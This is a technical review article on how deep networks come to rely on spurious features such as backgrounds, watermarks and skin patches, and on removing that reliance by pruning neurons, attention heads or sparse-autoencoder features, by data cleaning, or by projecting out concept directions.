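# Pruning and data cleaning as remedies for reliance on unwanted features in deep networks, and their side effects

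## What it means for a network to rely on an unwanted feature

A deep neural network is a function with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers build an image classifier by training the network on pictures that people have labelled with a class, such as "carton" or "landbird". They then measure its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy does not show which properties of a picture the network used. If many pictures of cartons carry the same watermark, a network can score well on cartons by detecting the watermark, but it will then make mistakes when the watermark is missing or appears on a picture of something else.

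Pruning switches off or shrinks the parts of a trained network that respond to the watermark. In sample removal, developers delete the training pictures from which the network learned the cue, then retrain it. Either remedy can remove too much. The part of the network that responds to the watermark may also help it recognise the lettering on a box, and the deleted pictures may include the only examples of an unusual kind of carton.

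Researchers call this kind of misleading accuracy the Clever Hans effect, or shortcut learning. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) describes Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that appeared to solve arithmetic problems. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintentional changes in his handler's posture and expression.

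### Unwanted, spurious and core features

An unwanted feature is any property of the input that a network uses for prediction against its users' wishes. A spurious feature is an unwanted feature that correlates with the label in the training data but may not when the network is in use. A core feature, such as the bird in a picture of a bird, defines the class and stays predictive when conditions change. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, add that every sample of a class contains the core feature, while only a fraction contain the spurious one.

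Reliance is the amount by which a network's predictions change when someone adds the unwanted feature, removes it or pairs it with another class. A feature can correlate with a class in the data without the network relying on it. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, reserves the word "spurious" for correlated features that the classifier treats as part of the class. Networks differ in how much they rely on the same feature. When *SwordBench* (2026) overlaid words such as "church" on photographs as transparent watermarks, accuracy on selected classes dropped sharply for some image models but did not drop at all for another, DINOv2.

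A group is all the examples of one class that have the spurious feature, or all those that lack it, and a group label records which group an example belongs to. For example, two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, notes in its formal definition that one feature can also accompany several classes.

### Four standing examples

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background, so that the combinations that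 are rare in training are common enough to measure.

The second example comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which publishes photographs of skin lesions. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. About half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment on a classifier whose training data had patches only in benign images. Inserting patches into images of malignant lesions significantly increased misdiagnosis. Results on ISIC need careful interpretation because versions of the dataset differ. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) used a version with eight diagnoses, where patches appear in only 1.5% of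 the training images of one class, the melanocytic nevus (a common mole).

ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, includes a "carton" class. Many of the carton pictures have a watermark in Chinese characters, usually across the centre, and often a web address or timestamp at the bottom right. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a widely used pretrained network, uses these watermarks to predict "carton". Linhardt and colleagues report that 43.8% of carton images are affected.

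Mulchandani and Kim trained networks to classify gender on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with eyeglasses in 10% of the male training images and none of the female ones. Accuracy on women with eyeglasses fell significantly. Sagawa and colleagues used CelebA to classify hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature. The smallest group in their training set was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. The eyeglasses version is less usual because the cue appears in only a small minority of one class and nothing about the dataset makes it obvious.

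### Why training picks up simple cues early

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to minimise the average error over the training examples, a method called empirical risk minimisation. The average contains no term that separates a bird from its background, so the network can learn any cue that reduces the error, and the cue that reduces it fastest has an early advantage.

A small model shows the mechanism. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The core feature always has the value $\beta_c y$, where $\beta_c$ is its strength. The spurious feature has the value $\beta_s y$ in a share $\alpha$ of the examples and $-\beta_s y$ in the rest. The model adds the two features, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. In the first steps of training, each weight grows in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. For the core feature this average is $\beta_c$. For the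 spurious feature it is $\alpha\beta_s - (1-\alpha)\beta_s = \beta_s(2\alpha - 1)$. The spurious weight therefore grows faster whenever

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c .$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, the background needs to be only about 11% stronger than the bird. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under a condition of this form, networks learn the spurious feature faster early in training. The proof covers networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an approximation under which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model, so it explains the tendency but doesn't guarantee it for every network in practice. Learning the background first also affects later training. Once the background gives the right answer for 95% of the examples, the errors on those examples are small, and most of the remaining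 training signal for learning about birds comes from the other 5%.

Strength here refers to several properties of a feature. Mulchandani and Kim list how often it occurs, how much of the image it covers, whether it sits in the centre and how little it varies. A watermark of fixed design across the middle of a picture is strong by most of these measures, whereas cartons vary more in shape.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, from 2020, in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck in each example. Each half predicted the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks, regularisation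 (penalties that keep a network from fitting its data too closely), adversarial training and ensembles made no difference. The 2026 paper reports that networks can use the photograph once one treats the top ranks of their spectrum as the most important features. This suggests that the 2020 result reflects a strong default of ordinary training rather than a limit on what networks can represent.

Other recent work qualifies the simplicity bias. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data that the rule leaves unexplained. A shortcut that fails on 5% of examples leaves 50 exceptions in a thousand and 50,000 in a million, so with enough data a more complex rule with fewer exceptions gives a shorter total description. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved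 from shortcuts to complex features in the way the theory predicts. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to pictures of digits and varied its brightness. The simplicity bias of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, helped while the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature. It hurt when the pixel was bright, and Muon, a procedure that learns features at a more even pace, did better.

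### Hard cases, and the dispute over "spurious"

Snow is not part of a dog sled, but dog sleds run on snow, so a person looking at a blurred photograph could reasonably take it into account. *Spawrious* accepts this use of context, but considers a spurious feature harmful when it is enough by itself to trigger the class with no such object in the picture. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) turned this criterion into a test by collecting real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. A network passes if it assigns the class a higher probability in genuine pictures of the object than in the photographs without it. Spurious features heavily influenced every tested model trained only on standard ImageNet.

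Whether a feature is useful also depends on the classes in the dataset. Hard ImageNet, a 15-class dataset, includes dog sleds and skis, and snow accompanies both. Snow therefore helps to tell dog sleds from howler monkeys, another class in the set, but not from skis. Mulchandani and Kim found networks that labelled dog sleds as skis but never skis as dog sleds. Cues also vary by model. *SpurLens* (2025), which searches for such cues in language models that accept images, lists goggles and a jacket as well as snow for dog sleds.

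*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) discusses a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, in which a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to find a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position and the frequency of pneumonia both differ between hospitals, so the token helps predict the disease by identifying the hospital. This information is real at the hospitals that supplied the data and may well lower the error rate there for as long as the differences between them last, but at a new hospital it is worthless or misleading. The same network, with its weights unchanged, can therefore use a cue that is predictive at one hospital and spurious at another.

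Bell and Wang argue that such cases are typical, and that whether a correlation is "spurious" depends on purpose as well as causation. In statistics the word means non-causal. They give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which are spuriously correlated in this sense because both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other. A model could still predict tides fairly well from moonlight. Of the 287 machine-learning papers they examined, only 12 used a causal definition. The others judged a correlation by whether it generalises (126 papers), whether it is relevant to the task (104), whether it does harm (80) or whether a human would use it (53), and some used more than one of these standards. Bell and Wang also object that researchers who demand generalisation rarely say which data a correlation should generalise to. No correlation holds under all conceivable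 conditions, so requiring a correlation to do so would make every feature spurious.

In toxic-comment detection, a feature can be unwanted even though it remains predictive. Online abuse disproportionately mentions minority groups, and this correlation is stable, but a filter that uses it will penalise harmless comments that mention those groups. The term "unwanted" therefore has to cover stable correlations as well as unstable ones.

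The survey is evidence about how researchers justify their choices, as classified by the people who conducted it. Causation still matters, because knowing that the token's position depends on technicians' habits is a good reason to expect the correlation to break. Whether the break matters depends on where the network will be used. Rieger and colleagues had conceded a similar point from the engineering side, that what counts as a right reason for a prediction depends entirely on the practitioner who deploys the model. Anyone who removes a feature therefore has to state first where the network is meant to be used. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether a loss of accuracy is damage or the intended result.

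### Measuring reliance

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. The following table shows why average accuracy cannot replace it. It compares two hypothetical networks on 1,000 test images, split evenly between the two classes, where 95% of the images have the expected background. One network uses only the background, while the other uses only the bird and is right nine times out of ten.

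| Group | Images | Accuracy, background only | Accuracy, bird only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| **Average over all images** | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| **Worst group** | | 0% | 90% |

A developer who compares averages would choose the network that has learned nothing about birds. Real networks can come close to this. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, the standard network of Sagawa and colleagues had an average accuracy of 93.8% but only 6.7% in the worst group. This also fits the account that networks learn simple cues first. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, and its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was still only 60.0%. It had fitted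 the few exceptions in the training data without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

Worst-group accuracy requires group labels and enough test images in every group. In the table, one extra mistake in a group of 25 lowers that group's accuracy by four percentage points. Sometimes a group is missing altogether. As *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes, researchers traditionally divide ISIC into three groups rather than four, because the cancerous images have no patches.

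A second pair of measures fills the gap by creating the missing images. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test data without the unwanted feature, and poisoned accuracy is accuracy on the same data with the feature added to every example. Linhardt and colleagues pasted the carton watermark onto images of both cartons and crates. The two test sets differ only in the watermark, so the difference in accuracy measures its effect. The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses. A pasted mark can cover part of the object and lower accuracy even if the network does not rely on the mark. And adding the watermark to every image does not produce the worst case, because the watermark helps the network classify cartons correctly.

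With many classes, a low worst-group score may simply mean that a class is hard to learn. Mulchandani and Kim therefore measure spurious misclassifications. They take images of one class that contain another class's spurious feature and compute the percentage that the network assigns to that other class, such as the percentage of dog sleds in snow that it classifies as skis. The network might classify some of those sleds as skis even without snow, so this percentage is most informative when compared with the same percentage for images that lack the feature.

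### Two places to intervene

Developers can act on the trained network or on the data that trained it. (Other methods change the training objective or add new data, and a 2026 comparison by Delzer and Bender, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tests several of them.)

Pruning requires access to the network's weights and internal activity, but not to the original training set. Developers usually need examples with and without a known feature to find the components that carry it, and clean examples to check that the rest of the network still works. Linhardt and colleagues consider a user who has a network from a third party, no training data, and only a few hundred clean images per class, in which the unwanted feature never appears. This user can measure only clean accuracy, so a network with a serious flaw will look sound.

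Sample removal requires the training set, enough computing power to retrain, and a criterion for choosing what to delete. Finding a mislabelled sample takes no knowledge of the spurious feature. A confounded sample, however, is usually correctly labelled and shows the spurious feature together with its usual class, like a man with eyeglasses in CelebA. Group labels identify such samples directly. Without them, researchers have used a network's behaviour early in training, reasoning that the examples it gets right first are those with the easy cue. Mulchandani and Kim found that this works when the cue is much stronger than the core feature but fails for the eyeglasses, even when half of the men wear them. When an attacker has planted triggers, there is the same choice between changing the network and changing the data, but the triggers may be harder to find because the attacker may have designed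 them to escape notice.

Wherever developers intervene, they need some examples in which the feature appears without the class, or the class without the feature, to decide how much to remove and to check whether the removal worked. Delzer and Bender found that these examples are often the scarcest, and that a validation set with very few members of the minority groups is an unreliable basis for choosing between models or settings.

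## Switching off neurons, attention heads and learned sparse features

A developer who suspects that a trained network relies on an unwanted feature, such as a background or a watermark, can look for the components that carry it and switch them off, leaving the other weights unchanged. The developer disables candidate components to see how the predictions change (a test called ablation), removes those that support the unwanted feature, and measures accuracy again in every group. The result depends heavily on the type of component. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to attention heads and to "sparse features", which a second network learns from the activity of the first.

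### Ablation and attribution

A component's activation is the number, or list of numbers, it outputs for a given input. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, so the component still makes its usual contribution but its output no longer varies with the input.

Suppose a neuron outputs 9 for pictures with a land background and 11 for pictures with a water background. The later layers have only received values near 10. Setting the neuron to zero gives them a value far outside that range, so predictions may change for reasons unrelated to the background. Setting it to the average, 10, removes the difference between land and water and disturbs little else. But the average depends on the dataset. If 95% of the pictures show water, it is 10.9, and the network will treat every picture as if it had a water background. Sparse features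 are inactive on most inputs, so zero is an ordinary value for them.

Let $m$ be a measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct class. The effect of changing an activation from $a$ to $a'$ on an input $x$ is

$$m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x) .$$

Computing this effect exactly takes a separate run of the network for every component, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution is faster. It estimates the effect as the gradient of $m$ with respect to $a$, multiplied by $a' - a$, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components.

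The estimate fails where the output has levelled off. For example, if $m$ is the smaller of $a$ and 1, and $a$ is 3, the gradient and the estimate are both zero, yet setting $a$ to zero lowers $m$ by 1. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) checked such estimates against exact ablations in a small language model. The estimates were mostly good but too low for some components in the earliest layers. Integrated gradients, computed using gradients at ten points between the old and new values, improved the estimates but required more computation.

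Some researchers instead choose candidates by reading descriptions of what a component responds to or by correlating its activation with the unwanted feature. Both methods find components that carry information about the feature, but the network may not use that information for its prediction, so researchers still need to check by ablating the components.

### Removing location heads from CLIP

CLIP, a model with one part for images and one for text, learns from captioned pictures to produce similar vectors for a picture and its description. It can then classify birds without further training. A user writes a description of each class, and CLIP predicts the class whose description has the vector most similar to the picture's.

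In the versions discussed here, the image part is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from the patches and add their results to a running total. The final image vector is therefore a sum with a separate term for each head, and a researcher can replace one term without changing the others.

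In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) first identified which components directly affect the model's output. In ViT-L, the middle-sized of their three models, they replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs, the main transformer blocks besides attention, with their averages. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Only the last four attention layers made much difference, which left 64 heads to examine.

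To label these heads, they collected 3,498 short image descriptions, written with the help of ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm finds the description along which the head's outputs vary most, subtracts that part of the outputs, and repeats the search on the remainder. The descriptions found for one head included "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", and those for another included an arch, a triangle and an oval. They read the lists, marked the heads concerned with geographic location or type of place, and mean-ablated their direct contributions, though they describe this step as zeroing in one caption. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

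| Model | Worst group, original | Worst group, location heads removed | Worst group, random heads removed | All Waterbirds images, original | All images, location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% | 73.1% | 84.2% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% | 77.0% | 84.1% |

The 25-point gain for ViT-L is the result people usually cite. But removing random heads from the same model gained 10 points in the best trial, so finding the right heads explains only part of the gain. In the other two models, removing the location heads beat the best random removal by only five or six points.

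The accuracies for each group show that some reliance on the background remained. Removing the location heads raised ViT-L's accuracy on landbirds over water from 47.7% to 72.9%, while its accuracy on landbirds over land barely changed, from 94.8% to 94.9%. The gap between backgrounds therefore fell from 47 points to 22. Accuracy on waterbirds over water fell by only one point in ViT-L, but from 69.8% to 62.3% in ViT-H. Some of that loss is probably intended, since the water had been helping the model classify these birds correctly. The loss also explains part of ViT-H's low worst-group score. The model now misses more than a third of waterbirds even when they are on water, and removing location heads cannot correct these errors.

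The later paper *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) also found specialised attention heads. On Waterbirds, most of the heads it assigned to the class mainly represented species. However, Gandelsman and colleagues found many heads with no single clear role.

### What a sparse autoencoder does and what it loses

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that developers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the few that are not. In the notation of Marks and colleagues, an activation $\mathbf{x}$ becomes

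$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}) .$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that direction is active on this input, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. These terms make up the reconstruction, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the remaining error. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. A sparse feature is one of these directions together with its activation. It is a component inside the network, whereas a spurious feature is a property of the input. Researchers hope that some sparse features will correspond closely to properties a person can name.

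The reconstruction is imperfect. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 times as many sparse features as there are numbers in the activation vector, and the error still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Replacing the activations passed from one layer to the next with their reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by between 0.24 and 0.58, depending on the layer. That increase is small compared with the effect of deleting those activations altogether, but it occurs before any features are removed.

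One way to avoid the cost is to add the error back after ablation. If $S$ is the set of sparse features to remove, the edited activation is then

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i ,$$

and nothing else in the vector changes. The drawback is that any trace of the unwanted feature in the error stays in the network. Discarding the error removes such traces, along with any useful information that the autoencoder failed to capture.

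### SHIFT: a person decides which sparse features to remove

Marks and colleagues applied this to a case where the training data could not be used to separate the unwanted feature from the core one. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a language model that is very small by current standards. The researchers kept the language model's weights fixed.

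Their method, SHIFT, has four steps. The researchers first used integrated gradients to find the 67 sparse features with the largest effect on the classifier's accuracy. A person then inspected each feature by looking at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose probability changed when it was ablated. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so it was marked for removal. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so it was kept. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features to be irrelevant to profession and, in the third step, set them to zero. The optional fourth step is to retrain the probe on the same biased data with those features still set to zero.

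The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that did not use gender would therefore score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
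| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining the probe | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 sparse features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The researchers had planned to run SHIFT on neurons too, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They instead used balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't need, to choose the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because they mean-ablated the neurons and zeroed the sparse features. But even with the advantage of balanced data, ablating neurons worked much worse than ablating sparse features, on both gender and profession.

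Using human judgement to choose which sparse features to remove also gave higher worst-group accuracy than choosing them by their effect on gender accuracy (76.0% against 62.9%). This may be because a sparse feature can affect gender accuracy and also carry information about profession. Selecting by effect would remove such a feature, whereas a person who reads its examples may keep it.

This is strong evidence for one favourable case. Pronouns and first names reveal gender in a biography, and they are easy to recognise in a list of example passages. A person can read 67 such lists in an afternoon, but a larger model and a less obvious cue could mean many more lists to read and less agreement about which features belong to the task.

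### Fifty labelled images

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN, April 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues replaced the human reader with a small set of labelled images. They fine-tuned two older image networks, ResNet50 and AlexNet, on Waterbirds and ISIC, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the final classification layer. For a few images, they recorded whether the spurious feature was present (1) or absent (0). They correlated these labels with each sparse feature's activation and set the 1% of sparse features with the highest correlations to zero. They then passed the decoder's reconstruction to the original classification layer, which they did not retrain.

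The labelled images can all come from one class. For ISIC, the researchers used 25 benign lesions with a coloured patch and 25 without. Because all 50 lesions are benign, a high correlation cannot simply reflect the difference between benign and malignant. The paper is inconsistent about which class it used for Waterbirds, naming waterbirds in the set-up and landbirds in the results.

With these 50 labels, worst-group accuracy for ResNet50 rose from 67.9% to 81.8% on Waterbirds and from 33.5% to 74.3% on ISIC. Average accuracy across groups also rose, by 8 points on Waterbirds and 11 on ISIC. AlexNet's worst-group accuracy improved from 20.2% to 45.6% on Waterbirds and from 38.6% to 51.6% on ISIC, but remained lower than ResNet50's on both datasets.

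The researchers compared their method with two that retrain on labelled groups. Deep feature reweighting fits a new final layer to group-balanced data, and group subsampling discards examples until all groups are the same size. With 25 labels in each of the four groups, deep feature reweighting gave ResNet50 a worst-group accuracy of 20.6% on ISIC, well below the untreated network, while muting sparse features gave 74.9%. For AlexNet on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting did better, with 58.4% against 41.2% for muting. Retraining also gained more from extra labels. With 200 per group, subsampling brought AlexNet to 72.1% on Waterbirds, while muting reached 50.3%. This is as one would expect, because muting only switches features off. Once it has found the right sparse features, more labels help little, and it cannot give more weight to a core feature that the network has learned badly.

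For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply as the researchers muted the first few sparse features, then stayed level until they had muted more than 70%. They take this to mean that users don't need to tune the percentage. The plateau also suggests that most of the sparse features matter little to this two-class task, so it is weak evidence that one could mute as large a share in a network with a thousand classes.

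### Tests on many autoencoders

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test and ran it on more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs. The test, called spurious correlation removal, starts from a probe trained on biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender coincide. It ablates a fixed number of sparse features, chosen by their attribution to a second probe that detects the spurious feature. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains the score, which is 1 if the ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation and 0 if it recovers none. As a formula,

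$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}} ,$$

where $A_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a probe that never had the bias. On this scale the figures above give SHIFT, before retraining, a score of about 0.86 and the ablation of neurons about 0.44.

Typical scores in the automatic test are much lower. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured a widely used autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 language model. Ablating 10 sparse features scored 0.174 and ablating 500 scored 0.351, which left about two thirds of the lost accuracy unrecovered. The comparison with SHIFT is loose, because the model is different and SHIFT edits sparse features in many layers, while the test edits them in only one.

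Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs did worse on this test as the number of sparse features grew. They suspect that large autoencoders split a concept such as "female" into separate sparse features for, say, names, pronouns and job titles. A related fault is absorption, in which a sparse feature for a general concept doesn't activate in some cases because a more specific one does so instead. In their example, a feature for words beginning with S is active on 95% of such words but fails on the rest for no apparent reason. On Gemma, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, scored best and generally improved with size. They had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

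Chanin's audit casts doubt on these rankings. He used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a set of artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could check directly whether an autoencoder had found them. An ideal autoencoder made from the true directions scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 10 features ablated, the score correlated moderately with true quality (a rank correlation of 0.65 on one measure). With 500, better autoencoders tended to score worse (−0.64). On real language-model activations, the score with 500 features ablated also fell as the autoencoders trained longer. Chanin advises against using the test at all.

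He objects to using the score to rank autoencoders. The score still measures how much accuracy a particular ablation restored to a particular probe, and a developer who only wants to repair one classifier can measure that directly. But that developer should not choose an autoencoder by its rank on this benchmark, and may not need one. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks, and Chanin cites work in which a direction computed from the difference between two group averages steered a model better than sparse features did.

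### Redundancy and the return of a removed feature

A network can hold the same information in several places, which can mislead a developer who tests components one at a time. Suppose two neurons detect water and the output depends on whichever is more active. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so both look harmless, but ablating both would stop the prediction from relying on the background. The developer therefore has to test components in sets and measure reliance again after each removal.

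Marks and colleagues measured how widely information can be spread in a grammatical task, the choice between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 sparse features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. Ablating a few sparse features destroyed the ability, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect. If gender information is spread in the same way, removing the 55 most important neurons for gender would leave most of the other neurons that carry it in place, which would fit the gender accuracy of 73.2% in their experiment.

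Sparse features reduce this problem without solving it. In Chanin's measurement, the score doubled when the number of ablated features rose from 10 to 500, so features far down the ranking still carried some of the unwanted information. The list of candidates also depends on the autoencoder's random starting point. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their features.

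In CLIP, location information can also reach the final vector indirectly. Gandelsman and colleagues removed only each location head's direct contribution to that vector, but the output of a head in an earlier layer also feeds into later layers, whose heads can pass it on. Some of the 22-point gap that remained in ViT-L may have come through this indirect route, and some through heads that nobody had labelled as location heads, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

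Further training can restore reliance that ablation has removed. Ablation does not change the training data, so the unwanted feature still predicts the label there. If any remaining component carries some information about the feature, training will tend to increase the weight on that component.

The retraining step of SHIFT is a limited test of this. The new probe learned from the same biographies of male professors and female nurses, where using gender would have given it a perfect score. Its gender accuracy still fell from 54.0% to 52.0%, and its worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points. Too little information about gender seems to have remained for the probe to use.

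In that experiment, however, only the probe could change, because the language model's weights were fixed. When developers fine-tune a whole network, the earlier layers can learn to encode the unwanted feature in components that are still active. If developers set some weights to zero without holding them there, training can also make them nonzero again. Holding the ablation in place throughout training prevents this, but the earlier layers can still encode the feature in other components. A network that passed the group tests after pruning therefore has to pass them again after any fine-tuning on the original data.

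## Removing a feature's direction from a network's activations

Ablating single neurons works poorly when many neurons carry an unwanted feature and each also carries other features. A developer can instead treat all the activations in a layer as one vector and remove only the direction in which the unwanted feature changes it. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of directions, which someone must then sort. Other methods look for the harmful direction directly, by comparing images with and without the feature or by examining how images within one class differ.

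### Many neurons, one direction

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and adding a watermark to a picture raises the first neuron's activation by 2, lowers the second's by 1 and raises the third's by 2. All three also respond to edges, colours and lettering, so none of them is specific to watermarks. But if the watermark has about the same effect on every picture, the change in activations is always close to a multiple of the vector (2, −1, 2), so the feature lies along one direction even though it involves every neuron in the layer.

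Ordinary training does not ensure that each feature gets its own neuron. The next layer computes weighted sums of the activations, and a weighted sum can respond to the direction (2, −1, 2) as easily as to a single neuron. Neurons are also scarce, and *Spurious Features Everywhere* points out that the last layer before classification in ResNet50 has only 2,048 of them for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An earlier study labelled these neurons one at a time, and some were labelled a core feature for one class and a spurious feature for another, although the pictures had little in common. For the hummingbird class, the five most important neurons picked out similar groups of pictures and missed the bird feeders that appear in many hummingbird pictures. Five directions picked out more varied groups, including one of feeders.

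### Fitting a concept activation vector

A concept activation vector is a direction that separates the activations of examples with some property from those of examples without it. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues credit the idea to Kim and colleagues and use it to remove artefacts, their word for unwanted features such as watermarks.

To fit the vector, a developer collects pictures of cartons with the watermark and pictures of cartons without it, runs them through the network, and records the activation vector $\mathbf{a}_i$ of each picture at a chosen layer. The label $t_i$ is +1 if the watermark is present and −1 if it is absent. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart. Anders and colleagues used a support vector machine, which in its standard form minimises

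$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 + \eta\sum_i \max\bigl[0,\; 1 - t_i(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_i + \beta)\bigr] .$$

The sum penalises pictures on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, $\beta$ sets the position of the boundary, and $\eta$ controls the balance between the two terms. The weight vector $\mathbf{v}$ is perpendicular to the boundary, and scaling it to length 1 gives the concept activation vector.

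Kim and colleagues used such vectors to test whether a network relies on a feature, by measuring how a class score changes when the activations move slightly along $\mathbf{v}$. It makes sense to run this test before removing a direction.

Both sets of pictures should come from the same class, or $\mathbf{v}$ will also contain the difference between, say, cartons and crates. Even within a class, the classifier uses anything that separates the two sets. Anders and colleagues tried to remove rounded picture corners from the ImageNet class "stole", a kind of shawl. Every picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. When they removed the fitted direction at a late layer, the network relied less on the stole and more on the corners.

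### The projection in P-ClArC

Anders and colleagues call their method projective class artifact compensation, or P-ClArC. It starts from a reference point $\mathbf{z}$, the average activation of the pictures without the artefact. The number $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}$ measures how far an activation extends along the artefact direction, and $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ is the usual value for clean pictures. The excess is therefore $\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{z})$, and subtracting that much of $\mathbf{v}$ gives

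$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \bigl[\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{z})\bigr]\,\mathbf{v} = (I - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top)\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{z} .$$

The first term on the right removes the whole component along $\mathbf{v}$, and the second puts back the clean value.

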